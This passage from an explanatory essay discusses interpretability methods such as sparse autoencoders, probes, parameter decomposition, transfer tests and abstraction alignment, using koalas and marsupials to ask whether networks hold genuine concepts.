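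A readout can therefore recognize most of these categories almost as well when the network has not trained on pictures of them. This strongly supports premise 2, under nearly the right conditions. However, the figures are averages over all thousand categories, and koalas may have remained in the backgrounds of other photographs or under broader labels. The readouts also trained on far more labelled photographs per category than the few hundred in the koala experiment. As for premise 3, the second network could have reached 85.3 percent with features for parts that the removed categories share with the remaining ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on that network would be more informative about premise 3 than one trained on the standard DINOv2.

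### If no koala feature turns up

A search that finds no koala feature is weak evidence that the network lacks one. The autoencoder may have too few features to include one for koalas. Training reduces the average reconstruction error, and only about one ImageNet photograph in a thousand is labelled as a koala, so a koala direction would improve far fewer reconstructions than a better direction for grass or fur. The autoencoder also leaves some variation unexplained, up to 12 percent in the DINOv2 study, and koala information could be in that remainder.

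The autoencoder may also divide koalas among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose separate features respond to koalas seen from the front, koalas seen from behind, sleeping koalas and climbing koalas. Each might have a precision of 95 percent but a recall of only 25 percent, so an experimenter looking for a single koala feature would reject all four. Adding them would give nearly complete recall, but the experimenter would need labels to choose which features to add, so the result would again be a probe.

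A third possibility is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive when a more specific one is active. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for koalas and another for koalas carrying joeys. If the second feature's direction already includes everything the first would add, activating both uses two of the eight places without improving the reconstruction. Training can then produce a "koala" feature that is inactive whenever a koala is carrying a joey. An experimenter who tested it on photographs of koalas carrying joeys would conclude that it isn't a koala feature.

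If none of the photographs used to train the autoencoder shows a koala, nothing in the training favors a koala direction, even if the network separates koalas from all other animals. Including koala photographs creates a different problem, because they then help determine the features.

### If a koala feature does turn up

In the three-neuron layer with k = 1, using one feature per neuron gave a squared error of 1.13 on the koala photograph. A single feature with the direction (0.65, 0.57, 0.50) reconstructs the same photograph almost perfectly. If the autoencoder's training data contained enough koalas, training with k = 1 would favour this direction over one for ears alone. The experimenter would then find a koala feature with high precision and recall in a layer that has neurons only for ears, fur and a nose.

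The sparsity limit created that feature. When eight features can be active per token, training still favors combining components, though less strongly, because a single feature for ears, fur and nose leaves room for two others. An experimenter should therefore train several autoencoders with different limits. If the koala feature disappears as the limit k rises, it was probably a combination of components.

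A feature can also be narrower than its name suggests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines a feature from Google's language model Gemma-2-9B that seemed to represent living rooms. The paper scores the feature by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On English text, the feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On a French translation of the text, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase. It evidently tracked the English words more than the kind of room. A feature that picks out koalas perfectly in daylight photographs might likewise fail on drawings, or on koalas at night.

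Fel and colleagues note that ordinary sparse autoencoders produce different features in different training runs. If a koala feature appears in one run but not in the next, it may be a product of the method more than of the network. To make their features more consistent, Fel and colleagues required each direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

Fel and colleagues also doubt that directions are the right thing to look for. They suggest that DINOv2 may place each patch among the landmarks in several groups and add up the positions. A patch could be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a region around a landmark, and the activations of one layer would not be enough to identify the landmarks the network uses. Shapes can be ambiguous in the same way. A regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments (every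 point on one added to every point on the others), but also the sum of two triangles. They describe their evidence as preliminary, but if they are right, two experimenters could divide the same activations differently, one with a koala landmark and one without, and both divisions would fit equally well.

Even a stable feature with high precision and recall might not affect the later layers, and only a removal experiment could show whether it does.

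### Sparse features and plain probes

If an autoencoder's features matched the categories that a network uses, a probe that chooses among those features should need fewer labels than one that has to combine raw neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this, mostly using Gemma-2-9B, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on a front page or whether a place is in Manhattan.

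For each task, they picked the features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a linear readout to those features. They compared these sparse probes with five standard methods trained on the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe. They asked whether adding the sparse probes would help someone who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and then measures it on new examples.

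On average, the sparse probes did not help. With plenty of data, the sparse probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the final score. Sparse probes also gave no meaningful gain when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or reversed some of the labels. On eight tasks, the researchers changed the kind of text after training, for example by translating it, and the sparse probes often did worse than ordinary ones. The size of the autoencoder made little difference across versions with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features.

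The result for small training sets is the most relevant to koalas. A single koala feature should be easy to find from a handful of labels, so if autoencoders regularly recovered such features, sparse probes should have had an advantage there. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a network's true features might help only a little, and that better-designed sparse probes might still win. The experiments also used language models, so they provide no direct evidence about photographs. But they remove one of the better reasons to trust that an autoencoder's features are the network's own.

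The features can still help check what a probe relies on. On the task of distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the best features, with an AUC of 0.82, was active mainly on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that the ChatGPT samples ended in a full stop more often, while the human ones often ended in a space. A feature for eucalyptus leaves could expose a bad koala dataset in the same way. But the ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on a large body of other text, so they could have found the flaw without an autoencoder.

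### Dividing up the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain but not how the network computes them. Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights into parts instead. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights W as a sum of very simple tables, so that for an input x

Wx = (v₁·x)u₁ + (v₂·x)u₂ + … + a small remainder

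Each part measures how far the input extends along one direction, v, and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the output. There can be more parts than the table has rows or columns.

Many sets of parts add up to the same weights, so the method has three further requirements. As few parts as possible should be necessary for any one input. Each part should be as simple as possible, because otherwise the whole network could count as a single part. Finally, removing any combination of the parts that are unnecessary for an input should not change the network's output for that input.

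The phrase "in any combination" matters when parts cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to the "sloth bear" score for a photograph and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both count as necessary.

To find parts that meet these requirements, the researchers train another network to predict how important each part is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. They shrink the less important parts, sometimes by random amounts and sometimes by the amounts that do the most damage. Training penalizes any change in the output, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

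In these terms, a koala mechanism would be a part of the weights, or a small group of parts, that is necessary only for classifying photographs of koalas. Removing it would change the network's scores for koalas but not for sloth bears, wombats or grey cats. This is a stricter test than finding a koala feature, because the network must do something with koalas that it does with no other animal.

A network trained without koala photographs seems unlikely to pass this test. Training changes weights only in ways that affect the network's outputs for the training photographs. A part necessary only for koalas would not have affected those outputs, so training could have produced it only by accident. Decomposing the network would more probably show that it processes a koala photograph with a part it also uses for bears' ears and another it also uses for wombats' fur, in a combination that no training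 photograph required. That would be good evidence for the rival reading. A koala mechanism would be more plausible if the training data included koalas without labels.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with 67 million weights in four layers. They report that the parts were highly interpretable and split concepts less than transcoders, the activation-based method that Palit and colleagues used to trace probe scores. The parts also achieved a better balance between using few parts per input and reproducing the model's output. In attention layers, which combine information from different words, they found single computations spread over several units. They also used what they had learned about the parts to change how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit had the effect they expected.

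These results suggest that the method works on a real network, though that network was trained on text and is very small by current standards. The researchers say they are not confident their measure of simplicity is the best one. A different measure could divide the same weights differently, and a koala mechanism that appeared under only one measure would be as doubtful as a feature that appeared in only one training run.

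### The steering wheel and the speedometer

In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Daniel Filan interviewed Sharkey, one of the researchers, about an earlier version of the method. Filan asked what would happen if someone applied it to a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both active whenever the car is running. Describing them as one part is no more complicated than describing them as two, and it leaves fewer active parts. The method might therefore treat them as a single part, although anyone who knows cars would say they are different.

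Sharkey replied that it depends on what the car is supposed to do. If the car only has to get someone from A to B and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing the speedometer changes nothing, so the method can separate it from the steering wheel. The engine and the brakes are easier to separate, because the car often needs the engine but not the brakes. Filan concluded that the method needs widely varied inputs, since it may otherwise merge mechanisms that other inputs would have distinguished, and Sharkey agreed.

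The koala's ears, fur and nose raise the same problem. Suppose an experimenter decomposes a network using photographs in which every koala faces the camera and no other animal has round ears or a large dark nose. The parts for ears and noses are then always necessary together, and the method may merge them into one. The merged part would be necessary only for koalas, so it would look like a koala mechanism. Photographs of pandas and dark-nosed dogs would separate the two parts, because the ear part is necessary for recognizing pandas and the nose part is necessary for recognizing the dogs. Photographs of koalas from behind would also separate them, because they show the ears but not the nose.

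If koalas and eucalyptus always appeared together, the method could also combine them into a single feature. Like a koala probe, it therefore needs photographs of koalas without eucalyptus and of eucalyptus without koalas.

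## What marsupials add to the test

A koala's ears, fur and nose nearly always occur together, so a combination of features for these parts can pass many tests for a koala feature. No such combination picks out marsupials, a group that includes kangaroos, koalas and opossums. Marsupials are grouped together because they share an ancestor that was not an ancestor of the placental mammals, such as dogs, whales and people. The most familiar sign of this shared descent is that they give birth to tiny, undeveloped young, which finish growing attached to a teat, in many species inside a pouch.

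Most photographs show none of this, and the features they do show can mislead. Some marsupials and placental mammals look alike because they evolved to live in similar ways, which biologists call convergent evolution. The sugar glider, a marsupial, and the flying squirrel, a rodent, are both small, large-eyed animals that glide from tree to tree on a fold of skin between their front and back legs. The thylacine, an extinct Tasmanian predator, had a head and body much like a wolf's. Marsupial moles in Australia and golden moles in southern Africa both burrow through sand and have silky fur, heavy claws and no working eyes. Yet a sugar glider is more closely related to a koala than to a flying squirrel, and a wolf is more closely related to a whale than to a thylacine.

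If a network grouped sugar gliders with koalas and flying squirrels with wolves, features for round ears and grey fur could not explain the grouping. This makes "marsupial" a more demanding test than "koala", though perhaps an unfair one, because many people who know what a koala is would mistake a sugar glider for a squirrel.

### A test on unfamiliar species

Suppose an experimenter pretrains a network on images without marsupials, which for ImageNet means removing at least koalas, wallabies and wombats, then trains a readout to answer "marsupial" for photographs of those three animals and "not marsupial" for photographs of a wide range of placental mammals. The experimenter then tests the readout on photographs of species it wasn't trained on.

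The table gives invented results for three readouts. Each figure is the percentage of photographs that the readout labels "marsupial".

| Photographs | Memorized species | Shared appearance | Ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of koalas, wallabies and wombats | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Red kangaroos (marsupials that look like wallabies) | 12 | 94 | 95 |
| Marmots (placentals that look like wombats) | 4 | 70 | 9 |
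| Sugar gliders, thylacines and marsupial moles | 5 | 8 | 86 |
| Flying squirrels, wolves and golden moles | 4 | 7 | 11 |

All three readouts do equally well on new photographs of the species they trained on, so an ordinary test would not distinguish them. The readout that memorized its training species has learned "koala or wallaby or wombat" and rejects even red kangaroos. The readout that relies on appearance accepts red kangaroos, but it also accepts marmots and rejects sugar gliders. Only the third readout separates each marsupial from its placental lookalike.

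A real readout would probably fall somewhere in between, and even the last pattern would need careful interpretation. A network can't detect ancestry, only visible traits that correlate with it. For example, koalas, wallabies, wombats and sugar gliders all have two partly fused toes on each hind foot, while thylacines did not. These four animals belong to one branch of the marsupials, so the training labels fit that branch as well as they fit marsupials as a whole. A readout that accepted sugar gliders and rejected thylacines might therefore be tracking ancestry, but for that branch rather than for all marsupials, as the experimenter intended.

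Thylacines also raise a practical problem, because the last known one died in 1936. The photographs are old and black and white, and a readout could respond to their age, so the experimenter would need wolf photographs from the same period. A readout could also respond to backgrounds, because nearly all the marsupials in the table live in Australia. Virginia opossums, which are American marsupials, and dingoes, which are Australian placentals, would help separate "marsupial" from "photographed in Australia".

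The strength of this test depends on the number of species, not the number of photographs. A readout that picked the marsupial in each look-alike pair at random would get all three pairs right one time in eight, and adding a thousand photographs of sugar gliders would not change that. With ten pairs, it would get at least nine right only about 1 percent of the time.

### Ancestry in networks trained on photographs

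Nobody seems to have published this test on marsupials, but there is a similar study of birds. Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, trained a ResNet34 to name more than 10,000 species of birds from photographs. The training gave the network no information about families or orders. The network's last layer scores each species using a separate list of 512 weights, and Sun compared the species by the angles between these lists.

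The comparison partly followed ancestry. Sun measured this with a statistic called K, which equals 1 if related species are as similar as if their traits had drifted at random along the branches of the family tree. For 198 species with a dated tree, K was 0.415. When Sun shuffled the species names 999 times, the highest K was 0.363. The link with ancestry is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but K was not far above the highest shuffled value.

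When appearance and ancestry disagreed, the network often grouped birds by appearance. It placed tinamous, whose relatives include ostriches and kiwis, deep among the landfowl, such as pheasants and quails, which they resemble. It also grouped swifts with swallows, and owls with hawks and falcons. A network that does this with birds would probably group sugar gliders with flying squirrels. Many extinct birds were also grouped together, possibly because their pictures showed skeletons or paintings. Thylacine photographs would cause the same problem.

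Sun nevertheless concludes that the network separates inherited traits from convergent ones, because K reached 2.08 along a single direction, compared with at most 1.33 for shuffled names. But the method uses the family tree to find that direction. The result shows that there is a direction that follows descent, much as a successful probe shows that a category can be decoded. It does not show whether the network uses that direction.

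Other researchers have supplied the evolutionary tree during training. *Hierarchical Conditioning of Diffusion Models Using Tree-of-Life for Studying Species Evolution* (2024) studies networks that generate pictures of a requested species and represent each species as a list of numbers. The distances between these lists closely matched evolutionary distances when training used each species' place in the tree, but did not match them when training used plain species labels. *Discovering Novel Biological Traits From Images Using Phylogeny-Guided Neural Networks* (2023) divides each representation in two and trains one part with the tree. Only that part grouped species as the tree does. People supplied the ancestry in both cases, so neither result is evidence that a network would discover the marsupial group by itself.

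### Which new tasks come easily

So far, the evidence from transfer has been a network's success on one new category. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters make a stronger case for transfer by comparing many new tasks. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system’s algorithm*, they argue that two networks can give the same answers by different methods, and that the difference will show in which new tasks each network learns quickly. They compare this with the psychologist Edward Tolman's observation that rats that had wandered around a maze were later faster at learning routes through it. Tolman concluded that the rats had already learned a map.

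Their simplest example is the function 2x + 2. A network could double x and then add 2, or add 1 and then double, and the answers would always be the same. But suppose the network next has to learn 4x + 2. If it doubles first, it needs to change only one step, from doubling to multiplying by 4. If it adds first, it needs to change both steps, because 4x + 2 equals 4(x + 0.5). For 4x + 4, which equals 4(x + 1), the reverse is true.

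Morrison and colleagues trained 100 small networks on 2x + 2, then retrained copies of each on six pairs of new functions like these. They attributed a method to a network if, in at least five of the six pairs, the method correctly predicted which function the network would learn faster. They attributed "double first" to 13 networks, "add first" to 54 and neither to 33. They calculate that coin tosses would produce this many attributions less than once in ten trillion attempts. That calculation treats the six pairs as independent, although a network that learns 4x + 2 quickly will probably learn 8x + 2 quickly for the same reason. The result is good evidence that the networks consistently learn some kinds of function faster than others, but weaker evidence that the two methods explain why.

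Linear probes could not detect the difference, because they read both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from every hidden layer, whichever method the network seemed to use. Comparing the networks' activations did not reveal the difference either, and their weights contained only faint hints of it.

The other two experiments used pictures. In one, 60 image networks learned to sort pictures of squares, circles, ellipses and capsules, with the correct answer depending on the shape, its size and the shades of grey. The four shapes formed two groups. A network could detect each group as a whole, with a joint detector, or detect the shapes separately and combine them. A network with separate detectors should learn a new grouping of the shapes quickly, while one with a joint detector should be slow because it has never had to tell apart shapes in the same group. The method classified 29 networks as having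 joint detectors and 24 as having separate detectors. In the other experiment, which used coloured three-dimensional shapes, the numbers were 20 and 36.

This is close to the dispute about koalas, since a koala feature is like a joint detector and features for ears, fur and nose are like separate ones. It also suggests a test for marsupials. There are three ways to divide sugar gliders, flying squirrels, marsupial moles and golden moles into two pairs:

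| Division | One pair | The other pair |
|---|---|---|
| By ancestry | Sugar glider, marsupial mole | Flying squirrel, golden mole |
| By appearance | Sugar glider, flying squirrel | Marsupial mole, golden mole |
| By neither | Sugar glider, golden mole | Flying squirrel, marsupial mole |

An experimenter could train copies of one network on each division, using the same photographs, and compare how quickly they learn. A network organized by appearance should learn the division by appearance fastest and the other two more slowly, at about the same speed, because both require it to separate animals that look alike. If it learned the division by ancestry clearly faster than the division by neither, the network would already be grouping the two marsupials in some way. That grouping could still be based on the Australian scenery in the photographs, so the experimenter would want to repeat the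 comparison with other sets of four animals, including some with American opossums.

In their experiments, Morrison and colleagues knew which properties determined the right answer and could write down the competing methods in advance. Nobody can do that for a network that recognizes mammals, which limits the method's use for animals. The group's 2025 conference abstract, *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm*, describes an experiment on more natural images as still under way.

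The results also depend on how the network learns. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network by hand that plainly doubles first. Under ordinary training, it learned 4x + 2 faster, as expected. When they added a penalty for differences between its weights, it learned 4x + 4 faster, so by their method the same network used the opposite algorithm. They see two ways to respond. One is to say that the network's visible parts settle which algorithm it uses. In that case, the method is sometimes wrong, and nothing yet confirms that it is right for other networks. The other is to say that what a network learns easily is part of what it means to use an algorithm. Two identical networks with different learning rules could then differ in whether they group marsupials together, which would be an odd thing to say about having a concept.

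### What a network confuses with what

A network's mistakes can also reveal how it groups animals, without any retraining. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares a network's uncertainty with a human-made hierarchy, assuming that a network confuses things it treats as similar. For each picture, the method adds up the probabilities the network gives to the categories within each larger group.

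Their main measure, abstraction match, is the amount of uncertainty that disappears when moving from categories to groups:

M = H(categories) − H(groups)

Here H is the entropy, −Σ v log₂ v, where each v is the probability of one category or group. The measure is averaged over many pictures.

In an invented example, a network trained without koalas gives a koala photograph probabilities of 0.4 for wombat, 0.4 for sloth bear, 0.1 for wallaby and 0.1 for greyhound. The entropy is 1.72 bits. Grouping the animals by ancestry gives marsupials 0.5 and placentals 0.5. This lowers the entropy to 1 bit, so M, the reduction, is 0.72 bits. Grouping them by build gives the stocky animals (wombat and sloth bear) 0.8 and the slender ones 0.2. This lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits, so M is 1.00 bit. Grouping by build therefore removes more of the network's uncertainty than grouping by ancestry.

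An M of 0.72 does not support ancestry, because pairing the wombat with the greyhound and the sloth bear with the wallaby also gives 0.72, and those pairs make no sense by either standard. Any grouping removes some uncertainty, so an experimenter has to compare the marsupial grouping with arbitrary ones.

Boggust and colleagues define two further measures. Concept co-confusion is high when a network often divides its probability fairly evenly between two categories, as it might if it had trouble telling wombats from sloth bears. Subgraph preference is the share of pictures for which the highest value in one part of the hierarchy exceeds the highest value in another. For koala photographs, it could measure how often the highest value for a marsupial exceeds the highest value for a placental. But ImageNet has far more placentals than marsupials, so the placentals have more chances to produce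 the highest value.

The researchers applied their method to a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, which its creators sorted into 20 groups. The network classified 67.7 percent of the test pictures correctly. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74 percent of its uncertainty disappeared when those five categories were merged into "people". The network was confident of a single category or group in nearly half of its decisions, but these included only 18 percent of its mistakes. About half of its mistakes involved at least four unrelated concepts.

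The network split its prediction for one picture between shark, whale and dolphin. This is a serious confusion biologically, because sharks are fish and the other two are mammals, but it is reasonable given how alike the animals look. Boggust and colleagues suggest using a hierarchy based on appearance if appearance is all that matters. The network also learned the group "medium-sized mammals" poorly. That result is not evidence about marsupials, because the CIFAR-100 hierarchy puts possums in that group with raccoons and skunks, and kangaroos in another with camels and cattle.

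This approach is especially useful for koalas because it relies on the network's own outputs, without a readout that could have built the category. But the outputs don't reveal their causes. If a network divided its probability for koalas among marsupials, that could come from a marsupial feature or from several features for build and fur.

### Learning about marsupials from text

A network trained only on photographs has to identify marsupials by how they look. A language model can learn that koalas are marsupials from text, without processing any pictures, much as the blind zoologist knows about koalas without having seen one.

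*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model can form groups even if no text names them. The researchers invented eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree with three levels of branching. Things on the same branch shared invented properties. The researchers then mixed sentences about these properties, none of which mentioned the tree, into the ordinary training text of language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

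They then gave one of the eight things a new property and measured how far the models extended it to the closest relative, for which the property never appeared in training. The measure is

advantage = log p(new property) − average log p(control properties)

where each p is the probability that the model gives a property for that relative, and the control properties belong to more distant things. If the new property gets a probability of 2 percent and each control property gets 0.5 percent, the advantage is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4.

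The models extended the new property more readily within a group than across groups. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. They recovered the whole tree from a model with a billion weights, and nearly all of it from a smaller one, by clustering the activations for the eight names. The tree was tiny and lacked the many exceptions found among real animals, but the experiment shows that ordinary training on text can produce a hierarchy that supports inferences.

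Training on images as well seems to change this knowledge very little. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared seven language models with versions that were further trained on images. They asked each model questions such as whether a cat is a feline, along with variants whose correct answer was no. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well.

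The researchers also compared how the models arrange words internally, using a method by Park and colleagues. Park's group had found that language models represent levels of a hierarchy at right angles. For example, the direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals is at right angles to the direction for "animal". Models with and without image training arranged words in almost the same way, with correlations of at least 0.95.

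Image training did help the models use the information they had learned. On the task of identifying whether a written scene with a dog in it contained any mammals, the version with image training did better in six of the seven pairs. In the pair that Qin and colleagues studied most closely, it did best on groups whose members look alike. Marsupials vary in appearance, so we expect pictures to help little with them. Nearly all of such a model's information about marsupials as a group probably comes from text.

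### Inferring a pouch

Questions about marsupials test integration better than they test the other three claims about koalas, because integration requires inferences such as from koala to marsupial and from marsupial to pouch. A language model's correct answer that koalas have pouches would not show that it had inferred this, since many texts say so directly. Among the models that Sobotka and colleagues trained on equal amounts of data, the larger ones memorized individual facts faster and extended new properties less. A larger model may therefore be more likely to answer correctly about the koala's pouch, but less likely to have inferred the answer.

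A made-up property avoids this problem. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four language models questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. The models usually extended the property to members of the category and not to other things, answering 79 to 90 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the set of questions. But they were also more likely to extend it when the two things were similar. Their answers correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure based on people's judgments.

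Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activation that carries category membership. They searched for a set of directions along which they could copy values from one question into another and change the answer as if the membership had changed. Copying worked 80 to 85 percent of the time on a balanced set of questions, but 63 to 67 percent of the time on questions where membership and similarity conflicted. They conclude that the models do not separate membership from similarity, although part of the drop may come from questions that the models get wrong anyway.

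Sugar gliders would make a good test of the same kind. An experimenter could tell a model that sugar gliders are daxable, then ask whether koalas and flying squirrels are too. If the model extended the property to koalas but not to flying squirrels, it would be generalizing by ancestry. If it extended the property only to flying squirrels, it would be generalizing by resemblance, and it might attribute pouches to koalas because they resemble wombats.

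An image network needs another readout to answer "has a pouch", and that readout could easily be worthless as evidence. If the experimenter labels every marsupial in the training photographs as having a pouch and every placental as lacking one, the labels are identical to those for "marsupial". Training then produces the same readout as it would for "marsupial", so its answer for a koala adds no evidence. The labels differ only if the experimenter includes exceptions, such as numbats, which are marsupials without a true pouch, or female echidnas, which lay eggs and are not marsupials but develop a pouch in the breeding season. Male koalas have no pouch, so even a perfect inference from "koala" to "pouch" gives the wrong answer for about half of all koalas.

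Suppose a model trains on text about koalas and photographs of other animals, but no photographs of koalas. When given its first koala photograph, it answers that animals of this kind have pouches. It may have identified the koala from written descriptions and then used the text about koalas to answer, which would be a real connection between the koala's appearance and facts about koalas. Or it may have relied on the koala's resemblance to wombats. A first photograph of a sugar glider would help to decide between these explanations, because sugar gliders have pouches but the animals that look most like them do not.
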